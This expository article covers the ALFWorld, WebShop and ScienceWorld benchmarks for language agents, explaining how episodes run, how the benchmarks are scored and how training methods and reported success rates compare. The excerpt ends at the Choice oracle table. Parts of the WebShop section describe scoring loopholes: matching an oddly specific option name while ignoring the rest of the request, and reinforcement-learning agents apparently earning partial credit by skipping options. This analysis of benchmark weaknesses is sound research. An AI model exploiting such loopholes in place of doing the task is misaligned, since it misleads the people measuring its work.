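# ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld: what three simulated benchmarks show about planning by language agents

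## Text simulations as tests of language agents

ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld are text-based simulations in which researchers test language agents. A language agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly reads a description of its situation and chooses the next action. In ALFWorld the agent does household chores, in WebShop it shops online, and in ScienceWorld it carries out school science experiments. The agent acts by typing commands, and at the end a program checks whether it completed the task. Researchers often take a high pass rate as a sign that the agent can plan.

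### How a test runs

An episode is one attempt at one task. It begins with a task description and a first observation. An observation is any text the simulation returns. The agent types an action, and the simulation works out the effect, updates its internal record of where everything is, and returns a new observation. This repeats until the agent completes the task, makes an irreversible final choice, or runs out of steps.

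In an invented episode modeled on ALFWorld, the agent's task is to put a mug on the desk. The first observation places the agent in the middle of a bedroom with a bed, a desk, a shelf and a drawer. The agent types "go to drawer 1" and reads that the drawer is closed. It types "open drawer 1" and reads that there is a mug and a pencil inside. "Take mug 1 from drawer 1" puts the mug in its hands. "Go to desk 1" brings up a list of what is already on the desk. "Put mug 1 on desk 1" meets the goal condition, so the simulation ends the episode and records a success after five steps. If the agent had tried to take the mug before opening the drawer, it would have read only "Nothing happens" and used up a step.

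A language model only turns one text into another, so a surrounding program has to pass text between the model and the simulation at each step. The prompts that Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) print in *From Outcomes to Steps* give the model the task, the number of steps taken so far, the most recent observations and actions, and the current observation. The model writes out some reasoning and then one action between two markers. The program extracts the action, passes it to the simulation, and builds the next prompt from the result. The record of the past can be very short. The agents that Chen and Chen (2026) examined in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* receive only their last two steps, in a world where each observation shows only part of what matters (partial observability).

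The prompt often also contains an admissible-action list, which gives the actions the simulation will accept at that moment. With the drawer open, the list in the invented episode would include "take mug 1 from drawer 1", "take pencil 1 from drawer 1", "close drawer 1" and a "go to" command for every other piece of furniture. An agent that has the list can choose from it instead of composing a valid command itself. Researchers decide whether to supply it. In ScienceWorld the list can run to more than 100 entries at one step, so *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) replaces it with a set of command templates for the agent to fill in.

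Step limits also vary from paper to paper. *SuffiCE* (2026), which concerns reinforcement learning for agents, allows 50 steps in ALFWorld and 20 in WebShop, while *R3L* (2026) allows 25 and 15. An agent that needs 30 steps to finish an ALFWorld task would pass under the first limit and fail under the second, so results are comparable across papers only to the extent that their settings match.

Two measures of an agent's performance are easy to confuse. The success rate is the share of episodes in which the agent fully completes the task. The score is the average reward with partial credit, usually on a scale of 0 to 100. Suppose one agent earns rewards of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0 in four WebShop episodes. Its success rate is 50% and its score is 62.5. A second agent that buys something nearly right and earns 0.75 in all four episodes has a higher score, 75, but a success rate of zero. ScienceWorld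 also gives partial credit, for subgoals such as turning on the stove. ALFWorld results for language agents are normally success rates, without partial credit.

### The three benchmarks and why researchers built them

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) combines ALFRED, a collection of household tasks for a simulated robot that sees images, with TextWorld, an engine for text games. Each scene exists in both pictures and words, so an agent can learn a chore in words before attempting it as the robot. Most work with language agents uses only the text version. There are six kinds of chore: putting an object somewhere, putting two objects of the same kind somewhere, examining an object under a lamp, and cleaning, heating or cooling an object before putting it in its place.

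In WebShop the agent receives a shopping request, for example, to find a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for under $140. It types search queries, opens product pages, reads descriptions, selects options such as colour or size, and goes back if a product doesn't match the request. Clicking "Buy" ends the episode, whichever product the agent has chosen. Yao, Chen and colleagues at Princeton University (2022) filled the shop with 1.18 million products from amazon.com and paid crowd workers to write 12,087 requests.

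*ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) contains 30 tasks on ten topics from the elementary school curriculum, including melting, electrical circuits and plant genetics. In one task, the agent has to find out whether a metal fork conducts electricity. It fetches the fork from the kitchen, carries it to a workshop, wires it into a circuit with a battery and a light bulb, and checks whether the bulb lights. It then puts the fork in a blue box if it conducts or a green one if it does not.

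The ScienceWorld paper gives the clearest account of why researchers wanted such tests. Language models could pass multiple-choice science exams, but Wang and colleagues wondered whether they were only retrieving answers. A model could easily state the conductivity of a known material and still struggle to describe an experiment on an unknown one. Asking for written explanations did not settle the question, because graders usually compared each explanation with a single reference answer, and earlier work had found that this underestimated quality by up to 40%. A simulator avoids this problem because an agent can melt ice on a stove, over a campfire or on the kitchen counter, and the program only has to check whether it melted.

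Scoring by program also matters for training, which can take many thousands of attempts. Yao, Chen and colleagues wanted feedback that a computer could calculate without a person judging each purchase. Shridhar and colleagues observed that robot researchers already had simulators that supply endless practice, but that getting comparable feedback in language would mean hiring a person around the clock. Simulating text takes little computation because there are no images to render. Mistakes also have few consequences, since an agent in WebShop cannot spend anybody's money.

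### Prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Prompting leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The researcher writes instructions, usually adds one or two worked examples, and lets the model play. The best-known prompting method is ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting" (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which lets the model write thoughts between its actions. In the mug episode, the model might write that mugs in a bedroom tend to be in drawers or on desks, so it should check the drawer. A thought doesn't change the simulated room, but it becomes part of the prompt that the model reads when it chooses its next action.

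For each kind of ALFWorld chore, ReAct used three example episodes annotated by hand, with two of them in each prompt. The annotations include thoughts that break the goal into parts, record which parts are finished, and suggest where an object is likely to be. The control prompts used the same examples without the thoughts. ReAct outperformed the control on both ALFWorld and WebShop, as well as agents that earlier researchers had trained on a thousand or more tasks. That result did much to make the two benchmarks standard tests for language models.

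Fine-tuning on recorded episodes, also called imitation learning, changes the model's parameters. It starts from an expert's successful episodes. *From History to State* (2026) describes the usual way to prepare them, which is to cut each episode into steps and pair what the agent would have read at each step with the action the expert took. The mug episode would yield five training examples, one of which pairs the observation that the drawer is closed with "open drawer 1". Training then makes the expert's actions more probable by minimising −log p(a | x), where x is the text the agent reads, a is the expert's action, and p(a | x) is the probability the model gives to that action.

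Almost anything that completes the tasks can serve as the expert. ALFWorld and ScienceWorld come with hand-written programs that solve their tasks, and WebShop comes with over 1,600 recorded episodes by people. In *ZeroHero* (2026), which trains very small models of 5 to 50 million parameters, the WebShop expert is another language model already trained on the shopping task. Each episode yields many examples. In a variant of ALFWorld, 5,224 successful episodes gave 63,379 examples, or about 12 per episode.

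Reinforcement learning needs no recorded expert demonstrations. The model plays episodes itself, the simulation returns a reward, and training makes the actions from successful episodes more likely. In 2020, Shridhar and colleagues tried this on ALFWorld with an agent that composed its commands word by word, and it did not work. They estimated the chance of randomly producing a valid ten-token command at about 7 in 10^44, so the agent almost never received a reward to learn from. Today's agents start from language models that already write sensible commands, and they are usually also given the list of admissible actions.

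Deciding which actions deserve credit remains hard. If the only reward arrives at the end of a 50-step episode, it is unclear whether step 12 helped. Three methods are common in this literature. PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a second predictor, the critic, to estimate future reward from each point in the episode. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) runs a group of attempts at the same task and compares their outcomes. GiGPO (group-in-group policy optimization) also compares individual steps, by finding states that several attempts reached and in which the agent then took different actions.

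Liu, Kai and colleagues add a critic that predicts the probability of eventual success. In its simplest form, the credit for an action is the change in that probability, p(t+1) − p(t). If the prediction is 0.4 in front of the closed drawer and 0.8 once the mug is in view, opening the drawer gets a credit of 0.4. If the agent then goes to the bed and the prediction falls to 0.7, that move gets a credit of −0.1. Their full method also counts later changes, giving less weight to more distant ones.

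Researchers combine prompting, imitation and reinforcement learning. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) runs all three on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, and its reinforcement learning starts from a model already trained by imitation.

By 2026 researchers use the three benchmarks largely to train and compare small open models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. Chen and Chen call ALFWorld the "principal yardstick" for this work. Liu, Kai and colleagues train models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5 family and include two closed models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, only for reference. One reason for the focus on small models is that the strongest models have little room to improve, at least on ALFWorld, where *MemPlan* (2026) reports that frontier models with ReAct prompting score close to the maximum. The tests also take little computing time. Chen and Chen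 put an agent through hundreds of complete ALFWorld games and thousands of single-step probes in 15 to 40 minutes on one graphics processor. Researchers do still use large models to study how agents behave. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on all three benchmarks.

### From a high score to an ability to plan

Chen and Chen point out that people use scores on benchmarks like ALFWorld to decide which training methods for language agents to adopt. Many researchers also take these scores to measure something more general than skill at chores or shopping. *S3Gym* (2026) lists ALFWorld and ScienceWorld among the testbeds for "language-grounded planning". Yao, Zhao and colleagues wrote that ALFWorld challenges an agent "to plan and track subgoals". Wang and colleagues suggested that text environments could teach agents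 to plan more efficiently than 3D ones, and the Princeton group hoped that WebShop would help develop practical agents for the real web.

Planning here means choosing a sequence of actions by predicting what they will do and whether they lead to the goal. A routine, by contrast, is a fixed order of actions that needs little or no prediction. Someone who looks for a mug by opening every drawer from left to right is following a routine, and may well find the mug.

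The step from "this agent scores well" to "this agent can plan in the real world" rests on four premises:

1. The score records completed tasks.
2. Completing the tasks takes planning.
3. Success on held-out tasks, which the agent did not meet in training, shows that the ability carries over to new tasks.
4. The simulated tasks resemble real ones in what matters.

Each added assumption supports a stronger conclusion from a high score. If the score records completed tasks, the agent did the chores or bought the right products. If those tasks require planning, the agent planned during the test. If the held-out tasks are a fair sample of new tasks, the agent can plan for tasks it has never seen. These conclusions apply only to simulations, and extending them to real tasks depends on how closely the simulations resemble those tasks.

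Each premise can also fail while the others hold. Whether the score measures completed tasks depends on the program that checks them, and on whether a paper reports success rates or averages with partial credit. Whether the tasks require planning depends on how well a fixed routine could do on them. The premise about held-out tasks depends on how much they differ from the training tasks, and ALFWorld creates this difference by setting some of its test tasks in rooms the agent has never visited. The resemblance to real tasks depends on what the simulation leaves out. To heat an egg in ALFWorld, an agent types one line, which stands for a whole series of movements by the robot in the visual version of the same kitchen.

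## ALFWorld: household tasks in text

Every ALFWorld game exists in two forms, a 3D scene and a text game. The 3D scenes come from ALFRED and run in a simulator called THOR, which draws the images and handles the physics. The robot in THOR acts through small commands such as "move ahead", "rotate left", "look down" and "pick up". The text game skips the small movements, so an agent can cross the kitchen with a single "go to" command and heat an egg by typing one line.

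### How a 3D scene becomes a text game

To make the text version, Shridhar and colleagues describe each ALFRED scene in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), a formal notation for objects, actions, and the preconditions and effects of each action. The state of a game is a list of facts. For example, a player standing at a closed microwave with a mug inside is represented by four facts: at(player, microwave), in(mug, microwave), closed(microwave) and openable(microwave). Opening the microwave replaces closed(microwave) with open(microwave) and does not change the others. After each command, the TextWorld engine updates the list, picks a sentence template that fits the new state and fills in the names, so the agent reads that it has opened the microwave and sees a mug.

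At the start, the agent reads which pieces of furniture are in the room. After that, it learns only what its last command did and what is in front of it, and it never gets the list of facts.

ALFWorld has 120 rooms: 30 kitchens, 30 bedrooms, 30 bathrooms and 30 living rooms. Each has fixed furniture and appliances, which the benchmark calls receptacles, and portable objects such as apples and mugs, whose positions change from game to game. The training set has 3,553 tasks. The test set has 140 tasks in rooms that also appear in training (the seen split) and 134 in new rooms (the unseen split).

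ALFRED also contains step-by-step instructions written by people, like "turn around and walk over to the microwave". Shridhar and colleagues left these out and kept only the goal, which makes the tasks harder. They also made the set easier by dropping the ALFRED tasks that involve slicing food or carrying things in a portable container.

An agent has a short list of commands. It can go to a receptacle, open or close it, take an object from it, and put an object in or on it. It can clean, heat or cool an object with the right appliance, switch on a lamp, examine something, or check what it is carrying. Commands refer to items by number, such as drawer 3 or mug 1. The wording varies a little between versions of the software, so some papers show "move" where others have "put", and "use desklamp 1" where the original paper has "toggle".

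ALFWorld replies to a failed command with "Nothing happens" and gives no reason, so an agent that misspells "drawer" gets the same reply as one that tries to take a mug out of a closed drawer.

### The six kinds of task

The goals come from templates, two for each kind of task, which is why their grammar is slightly off.

| Task type | Example goal | What remains once the agent has found the object |
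|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | put some mug on desk | Take it to the desk |
| Examine in light | look at book under the desklamp | Pick it up, find a lamp and switch the lamp on |
| Clean and place | clean some bowl and put it in cabinet | Wash it at a sink, then take it to a cabinet |
| Heat and place | put a hot potato in fridge | Heat it in a microwave, then take it to the fridge |
| Cool and place | put a cool apple in microwave | Cool it in a fridge, then take it to the microwave |
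| Pick two and place | put two pillow in sofa | Deliver it, then find and deliver another |

The goal names kinds of things and not particular items. Any bowl in the room will do, and so will any cabinet.

In an invented example, an agent in a kitchen is given the task "clean some bowl and put it in cabinet". The first observation lists a countertop, a dining table, a fridge, a microwave, a sink basin and four cabinets, but no bowl.

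| Step | Command | Result | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | go to countertop 1 | A knife and some bread | Search |
| 2 | go to cabinet 1 | It is closed | Search |
| 3 | open cabinet 1 | A plate | Search |
| 4 | go to diningtable 1 | An apple and bowl 1 | Search |
| 5 | take bowl 1 from diningtable 1 | The agent holds the bowl | Follows from task type |
| 6 | go to sinkbasin 1 | The agent is at the sink | Follows from task type |
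| 7 | clean bowl 1 with sinkbasin 1 | The bowl is clean | Follows from task type |
| 8 | go to cabinet 1 | It is still open | Follows from task type |
| 9 | put bowl 1 in cabinet 1 | The goal is met | Follows from task type |

Steps 5 to 9 are the same in every clean-and-place task apart from the names (and an extra "open" if the chosen cabinet is closed), but the search varies. It could have taken one step if the agent had started at the dining table, or a dozen if the bowl had been in the last cabinet. The agent couldn't have planned the whole sequence at step 1 because it didn't know where the bowl was. It helps to know where bowls tend to be and to remember which places are already ruled out. Yao and colleagues note that a room can have more than 50 locations and that a hand-written expert program needs more than 50 steps for some tasks.

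ALFWorld scores each episode as pass or fail. An agent that runs out of steps while standing at the open cabinet with the clean bowl in its hands fails, just like an agent that never left the countertop. A success in 9 steps counts the same as one in 49.

ALFRED has a measure that gives partial credit. It splits a goal such as a hot potato on the countertop into three conditions: the agent has heated something, a potato is on the countertop, and that potato is hot. Putting a cold potato there satisfies one of the three. Shridhar and colleagues reported this measure only for their tests in the 3D simulator.

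### BUTLER, the first agent (2020)

Shridhar and colleagues built an agent, BUTLER, for the benchmark. Its text component is a small, purpose-built neural network that uses word representations from BERT, an early language model. At each step it reads the goal, the opening list of furniture and up to five recent observations, then generates a command word by word.

Shridhar and colleagues trained the agent to imitate an expert program, which splits each task into a fixed series of subgoals. For a heating task, these are to find the object, pick it up, find the microwave, heat the object, find the destination and put the object there. An agent that only copies recorded episodes of the expert never sees situations the expert doesn't get into, so they used DAgger (dataset aggregation). In this method the agent plays the game itself, and at every step the expert supplies the command it would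 have given from there. If the agent has gone to the wrong end of the kitchen, it gets a training example of how to recover. At first, though, the expert made all the moves, and its share fell steadily to 1% over 50,000 episodes.

A single BUTLER agent trained on all six kinds of task completed 40% of the seen tasks. Its score on the unseen tasks is 35% in one table of the paper and 37% in another, because Shridhar and colleagues chose among eight training runs in two different ways. The 37% comes from the run with the best training score. The 35% comes from the run that did best on the test tasks. Choosing a run that way would normally raise the reported score, but here it gave the lower number.

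Much of the 40% came from BUTLER's method of recovering from failed commands. The reply "Nothing happens" gives the agent no new information, so an agent that always types its most probable command tends to repeat the failed one until it runs out of steps. When a command failed, BUTLER used beam search to generate ten alternatives and tried the best five in order until one worked. Without this method, success fell from 40% to 19% on seen tasks and from 37% to 22% on unseen ones. When Shridhar and colleagues also replaced the interactive training with imitation of recorded episodes, success fell to 10% on seen tasks and 9% on unseen ones.

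They also trained a separate agent for each kind of task. In unseen rooms, these agents' success rates ranged from 100% for cooling and 74% for heating down to 24% for tasks with two objects and 22% for examining something under a lamp. The groups are small, with 21 cooling tasks and 17 two-object tasks in the unseen split, so one task moves either figure by five or six points.

Reinforcement learning made no progress because the agent almost never typed a valid command by chance. If it draws ten tokens at random from a vocabulary of about 20,700, the chance of producing a particular ten-token command is (1/20,700)^10, or about 7 in 10^44.

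Shridhar and colleagues tried two shortcuts for choosing commands. First, they let the agent choose from the engine's list of valid commands. It quickly overfitted to the training games without learning what objects are for or which actions have to come first, and it completed no tasks in the 3D simulator, which has no such list. They also tried filling in command templates with every object in the room, which in some scenes produced thousands of options at a single step.

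### From 37% to 98.5%

ReAct produced the first large improvement on ALFWorld with a prompted language model. Yao and colleagues tested it in 2022 on the 134 unseen tasks with PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Each prompt contained two of the three example episodes for a kind of task, and varying the choice and order gave six prompts. The model completed 71% of the tasks with the best prompt, 48% with the worst, and 57% on average. Only the examples and their order differed, so they accounted for the 23-point gap.

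Removing the thoughts from the examples lowered the best prompt's success rate to 45%. Yao and colleagues also tried prompts whose thoughts only restated the situation and what was left to do. These averaged 48%, and the best reached 53%. With these prompts, the model often misjudged whether it had finished a subgoal and struggled to guess where an object was likely to be.

ReAct's advantage over BUTLER is smaller than the gap between 71% and 37%. ReAct's prompts were specific to each kind of task, so the model always saw relevant examples, whereas BUTLER's 37% is for a single agent that had to learn all six kinds. BUTLER's six specialist agents, weighted by the number of test tasks of each kind, together complete about 52%. ReAct's best prompt still beats that comfortably, its average prompt beats it by five points, and its worst prompt falls below it. Yao and colleagues also mention that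 Micheli and Fleuret had done much better than BUTLER in 2021 with a fine-tuned GPT-2. They left that result out because the model had trained on all six kinds of task at once, but so had the BUTLER agent that scored 37%.

By 2025 reinforcement learning worked, even on models far smaller than PaLM. In *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) trained two Qwen2.5 models with their new method, GiGPO. The 1.5-billion-parameter model completed 4.1% of ALFWorld tasks before training and 86.7% after, and the 7-billion-parameter model went from 14.8% to 90.8%. Training took 150 rounds of 128 games each, or about 19,000 episodes. The reward was 10 for a completed task and 0 for a failed one, minus 0.1 for each invalid command. Unlike BUTLER, these models could choose from a list of admissible actions in the prompt. The 7-billion-parameter model was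 weakest on two-object tasks, completing 79% of them.

In October 2026, *MemPlan* reported that GPT-5.1 with ReAct prompting completed 132 of the 134 unseen tasks (98.5%), so any later model can gain at most two more. It took an average of 10.9 steps per episode. If the two failures used all 150 allowed steps, the successful episodes averaged about nine steps, so the model found most objects after looking in very few places. The MemPlan system, which uses a classical planning program to choose actions, completed all 134 tasks in an average of 6.9 steps.

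### Why GPT-4o scores 21%, 48% and 83%

Many of these numbers don't measure the same thing, so they can't simply be read as a record of progress. For example, published ALFWorld scores for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, range from 21% to 86%. In the table below, the 48% comes from Feng and colleagues and the rest from MemPlan.

| How GPT-4o was set up | Step limit | Past steps shown in the prompt | Success rate |
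|---|---|---|---|
| Commands only, no reasoning | 150 | Whole episode | 21% |
| Reasoning before each command | 50 | Last two steps | 48% |
| ReAct | 150 | Recent steps or whole episode | 83% |
| Commands only, plus a description of the game's rules | 150 | Whole episode | 86% |

(MemPlan's description of its ReAct runs gives the history as "recent" in one place and as the full episode in another.)

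The difference in step limits, 150 versus 50, probably explains little of the gap between 48% and 83%. GPT-4o with ReAct averaged 38 steps per episode. If its 23 failed episodes each ran to the 150-step limit, the 111 successful ones averaged only about 15 steps, and no more than about 27 of them can have taken over 50. At least 60% of the tasks would then still have been successes under the shorter limit.

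The step limit matters more for a weak agent. Without reasoning, GPT-4o averaged 127 steps, and by the same arithmetic its 28 successes averaged around 41. A limit of 50 would probably have turned some of those into failures. MemPlan's limit of 150 is also unusually high. BUTLER had 50 steps, and *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (Qu, 2026) also allows 50 on the same 134 tasks.

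The prompt seems to matter most. The 21% and 83% rows use the same tasks and step limit, and the main difference is that the model in the 83% row reasons before it acts. A plain-language description of the objects, actions and rules does just as well, at 86%. This suggests that GPT-4o scored lowest largely because it had trouble with the game's conventions. For example, ALFWorld requires "clean bowl 1 with sinkbasin 1" rather than the several steps a person might describe for washing a bowl.

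That leaves the 48% to explain. The prompt from Feng and colleagues asks for step-by-step reasoning and lists the admissible actions, but it shows only the last two observations and the actions that went with them. In the sample prompt they print, the agent is six steps into cleaning a mug, and one of the two observations it can still read is "Nothing happens." An agent with this prompt can't see which cabinets it opened five steps ago unless it repeats the information to itself at every step. Other ReAct-style agents usually keep a history of 64 exchanges or more, according to Li, Yan and Mortazavi (2026) in *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models*.

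The breakdown by kind of task fits this explanation. With the two-step history, GPT-4o completed 75% of the simple pick-and-place tasks but only 31% of the cleaning tasks and 22% of the cooling tasks. With ReAct in the MemPlan runs, it completed 88%, 74% and 90%. If an agent with a two-step history cools an apple and then looks in two places for somewhere to put it, its prompt no longer includes the cooling step. The two set-ups also differ in prompt wording and step limit, so the short history is a likely but unconfirmed cause. Training can overcome this handicap, since the Qwen models reached about 90% with the same two-step history.

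MemPlan also reports 54% for GPT-4o with ReAct in a version labelled LLM-DP, the name of another planning system. The average episode length in that row is 18.7 steps, which is impossible if the 61 failed episodes each used 150 steps. The row therefore seems to follow different counting rules from the rows around it.

### Copied rows and different test tasks

The 48% figure was still in use in November 2026, when *Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reported that its 7-billion-parameter model reached 96.1% on ALFWorld. The closed models in the same table are GPT-4o at 48.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 60.3%, both copied from Feng and colleagues. A reader who saw only that table would conclude that a small open model, once trained, beats the best closed models by more than 35 points, but a month earlier MemPlan had reported 98.5% for GPT-5.1.

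The 96.1% and the 98.5% aren't directly comparable either. Du and colleagues tested on the 140 seen tasks, drawing 128 at random for each of three runs, while MemPlan used the 134 unseen ones. Du and colleagues say their protocol matches that of the methods they compare against. If that is right, GiGPO's 90.8% is also for seen tasks and shouldn't be compared directly with BUTLER's 37% or ReAct's 71%.

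Their agent also has more information than the GiGPO agent did. It sees the whole conversation and how many actions it has left, whereas the GiGPO agent saw two past steps. Some of their agent's 5.3-point lead could come from this extra information rather than from the new training method.

Papers in this field often copy scores from earlier work, mostly because rerunning every method takes a lot of compute. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) includes new runs of two methods and takes the scores of all the others from earlier papers. It keeps the two-step history and the 50-step limit from Feng and colleagues, which makes the scores easier to compare, but it trains for 250 rounds, while Feng and colleagues trained for 150 and Du and colleagues for 100.

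The scores of trained agents are fairly reproducible, to within one to three points, when other people repeat the work. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports new runs of three earlier methods on the 1.5-billion model, two of which Feng and colleagues had also tested. GiGPO scored 85.5%, against 86.7% in their paper. GRPO, the simpler method that GiGPO extends, scored 75.8%, against 72.8%.

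But new methods often win by about that much. Du and colleagues beat the copied GiGPO score on the 1.5-billion-parameter model by 3.4 points. The software also affects scores. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives separate results for the old and new versions of Verl-agent, the program that Feng and colleagues released for running these experiments.

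## WebShop: buying a product that fits a request

People wrote both the requests and the product listings in WebShop, whereas ALFWorld's goals come from a dozen templates and its rooms hold a fixed set of objects. An agent can reach any WebShop product with a search and a few clicks. Most of its work is reading long, messy listings and deciding whether one fits the request.

### Four kinds of page and a keyword search

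Yao and colleagues at Princeton scraped WebShop's 1.18 million products from five categories on amazon.com: fashion, makeup, electronics, furniture and food. Each listing has a title, a description, a price and often options, and its text averages about 263 words. An agent moves between four kinds of page.

| Page | What the agent sees | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The request and a search box | Type a query |
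| Results | Ten products at a time | Open a product, turn the page |
| Item | One product, its price and its options | Select options, open the details, buy |
| Item detail | The full description or overview | Return to the item page |

The agent types only on the search page and clicks buttons everywhere else. Every other page has a button that leads back to the search box. The "Buy" button appears only on the item page, so an agent that hasn't learned the layout may try to buy from the wrong page. *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that kept clicking "Buy Now" on a detail page, getting an error each time, until it ran out of steps.

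The search engine ranks products with BM25, a standard keyword formula. A listing gets points for each query word it contains, with more points for rarer words and a correction for long listings. Synonyms don't match. The same query always returns the same 50 products in the same order.

Pasting the whole request into the search box works badly. The product it describes appears on the first page nearly a third of the time, and more than half of the time it isn't among the 50 results. Yao and colleagues' guide for their human shoppers says they need to "hack the search engine a little bit". One worker, looking for white blackout shades 66 inches wide and 66 inches high, found a match only after changing the query to "66 x 66 blackout shades", because sellers tend to write measurements with symbols.

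People use WebShop as an ordinary web page in a browser, while models read a stripped-down text version. The 2022 agents also received the product pictures, but an agent trained without them did almost as well, succeeding on 28.4% of requests compared with 29.0%.

### Hidden attributes

To score purchases automatically, Yao and colleagues needed a list of attributes for each product. They used a statistical measure (TF-IDF) to find two-word phrases that stand out in the titles and descriptions of each product category. They then read the top 200 phrases for each category and kept the ones that made sense as properties. For example, "dry skin" can describe what a cream is good for, but "hair color" is too vague to describe a product. This left 670 attributes, with an average of about three per product. The agent never sees a product's attribute list, although the same words often appear in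 the listing.

Crowd workers then wrote the requests for 15 cents each. A worker saw one product with its title, category, attributes and options, ticked the attributes and options to mention, and wrote a request for it in their own words. Workers were told not to copy the title. Each request also has a price limit somewhat above the product's real price. The 12,087 requests average about 16 words, and each has a target product and a checklist that the agent can't see.

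Yao and colleagues admit that some attributes on the checklists are too generic, such as "easy to use", and that some options are oddly specific, such as "d17(dedicated right, back)". An agent can search for such a specific option name, find the target product and ignore the rest of the request.

### The reward formula

When the agent clicks "Buy", a program compares the purchase with the checklist:

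reward = type × (attributes matched + options matched + price met) / (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

"Attributes matched" is the number of requested attributes on the chosen product's hidden list. "Options matched" is the number of requested options that the agent selected before buying. "Price met" is 1 if the product costs no more than the limit and 0 otherwise. The denominator is the highest total the numerator can reach, and its extra 1 is for the price. "Type" is a number between 0 and 1 that lowers the reward if the agent buys the wrong kind of product.

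The WebShop paper gives the example of a request for black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain and have puffy soles, for less than $90. The checklist has two attributes ("waterproof" and "soft sole"), one option (the colour black and blue) and the price limit, so the denominator is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. If the agent buys sneakers, the type factor is 1, and the reward is the fraction of these four items that the product matches.

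| Purchase | Attributes | Option | Price | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the whole request | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4/4 = 1 |
| Waterproof, but with a hard sole | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Right shoe, but the agent didn't select the colour | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Right shoe and colour, but it costs $95 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Hard sole, and no colour selected | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/4 = 0.5 |

The hard-soled shoe contributes 75 points toward the average score but is a failure in the success rate, because only a reward of exactly 1 counts as a success.

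The type factor stops agents from collecting points for unrelated products. Without it, an agent asked for plant-based meat could get a high reward for buying butter, because both can be cruelty-free, free of GMOs and available in packs of two. The program compares the nouns in the titles of the chosen product and the target, checks whether the products share an Amazon category, and sets the factor to 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1. The rule in the paper's appendix looks like a misprint, because it gives 0.5 to a product with a similar title and the same categories as the target, so the target itself could never earn more than half the reward.

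### Substitutes that pass and good purchases that fail

The agent earns the full reward for any product of the right type that meets the checklist, even if it isn't the target product the worker was looking at when writing the request. A request for a red shirt, for example, may match hundreds of products in the shop. Accepting any match makes the test fairer, and also easier than finding one particular product among 1.18 million.

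Errors in the other direction are more of a problem, because the program looks for exact matches. If the checklist says "lightweight" and the listing says "easy carry", the program rejects a product that a person would accept. To check how often this matters, Yao and colleagues rescored by hand 100 purchases by average workers and 100 by their best workers. They gave credit for a synonym only if the requested wording appeared nowhere in the listing, so a shopper who was asked for cyan and picked blue still got no credit if cyan was available.

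Average workers scored 76.3 by hand and 74.9 automatically, while the best workers scored 89.9 by hand and 81.5 automatically. The hand score was never lower than the automatic one on any part of any purchase. The wider gap for the best workers makes sense, because a larger share of their failures come from differences in wording rather than real mistakes.

Yao and colleagues made this comparison only for scores, so it doesn't show how many failures should have been successes. But 8.4 points is a lot. If a typical request has four items, like the sneaker request, each item is worth 25 points, and the program wrongly withheld credit for about 34 items over 100 purchases.

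Some suitable purchases fail by design. The guide for human shoppers gives the example of a request for blue ankle socks. One pair looks blue in its picture, but buying it doesn't count as a match because the text doesn't mention the colour.

### The 2022 agents and their trouble with options

Yao and colleagues tested their agents and human shoppers on 500 requests, drawn at random from the same pool as the training requests.

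| Shopper | Score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rule baseline | 45.6 | 9.6% |
| Imitation learning | 59.9 | 29.1% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 62.4 | 28.7% |
| All human workers | 75.5 | 50.0% |
| Human experts | 82.1 | 59.6% |

The rule baseline, a script, pastes the whole request into the search box and buys the first result without selecting any options. It gets nearly half of the available points without reading any listings, which shows that the score is a much more lenient measure than the success rate.

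The imitation agent consists of two small language models trained on 1,012 recorded episodes by people. One model turns the request into a search query, and the other picks a button on each page. The third agent in the table starts from this one and continues to train the button-picker on the reward. Reinforcement learning without the imitation stage did worse than the script. (The trained agents did about as well on the live Amazon site as in the simulation.)

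The human experts were the top seven of 13 crowd workers who had passed a qualifying test. Five of them took part in the final comparison, along with three other workers. The best of these workers succeeded on 69.5% of requests and the weakest on 10%, about the same as the script. The weaker workers were mostly impatient, searching once and buying something that looked right without checking the options.

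Of all the parts of the score, the options had the largest gap between agents and people. Human experts selected 73.9% of the requested options, and the imitation agent selected 45.2%. When the request was for blackout shades, the expert searched twice, opened two products, selected the size and colour, and earned the full reward in eight actions. The agent trained with reinforcement learning searched once, opened one product and bought it without selecting any options, earning 0.2 in three actions.

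Reinforcement learning made this worse. The average episode fell from 9.4 steps to fewer than five, and the share of options selected fell to 38.9%. The scores for attributes, type and price all rose, so the average score went up even though the success rate fell slightly. Partial credit probably encouraged the change, because an agent that selects no options can still earn 0.75 on a request like the one for sneakers.

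### A shopper that can see the answers

To find out whether searching or choosing was harder, Yao and colleagues built a program called the Choice oracle. It receives a search query and has access to the hidden checklist and the reward function. It opens every product in the results, tries every combination of options and buys whichever gives the highest reward. This takes hundreds or thousands of steps per request.

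| Query given to the oracle | Oracle's success rate |
|---|---|
| The request itself | 85.4% |
| The imitation agent's query | 84.2% |
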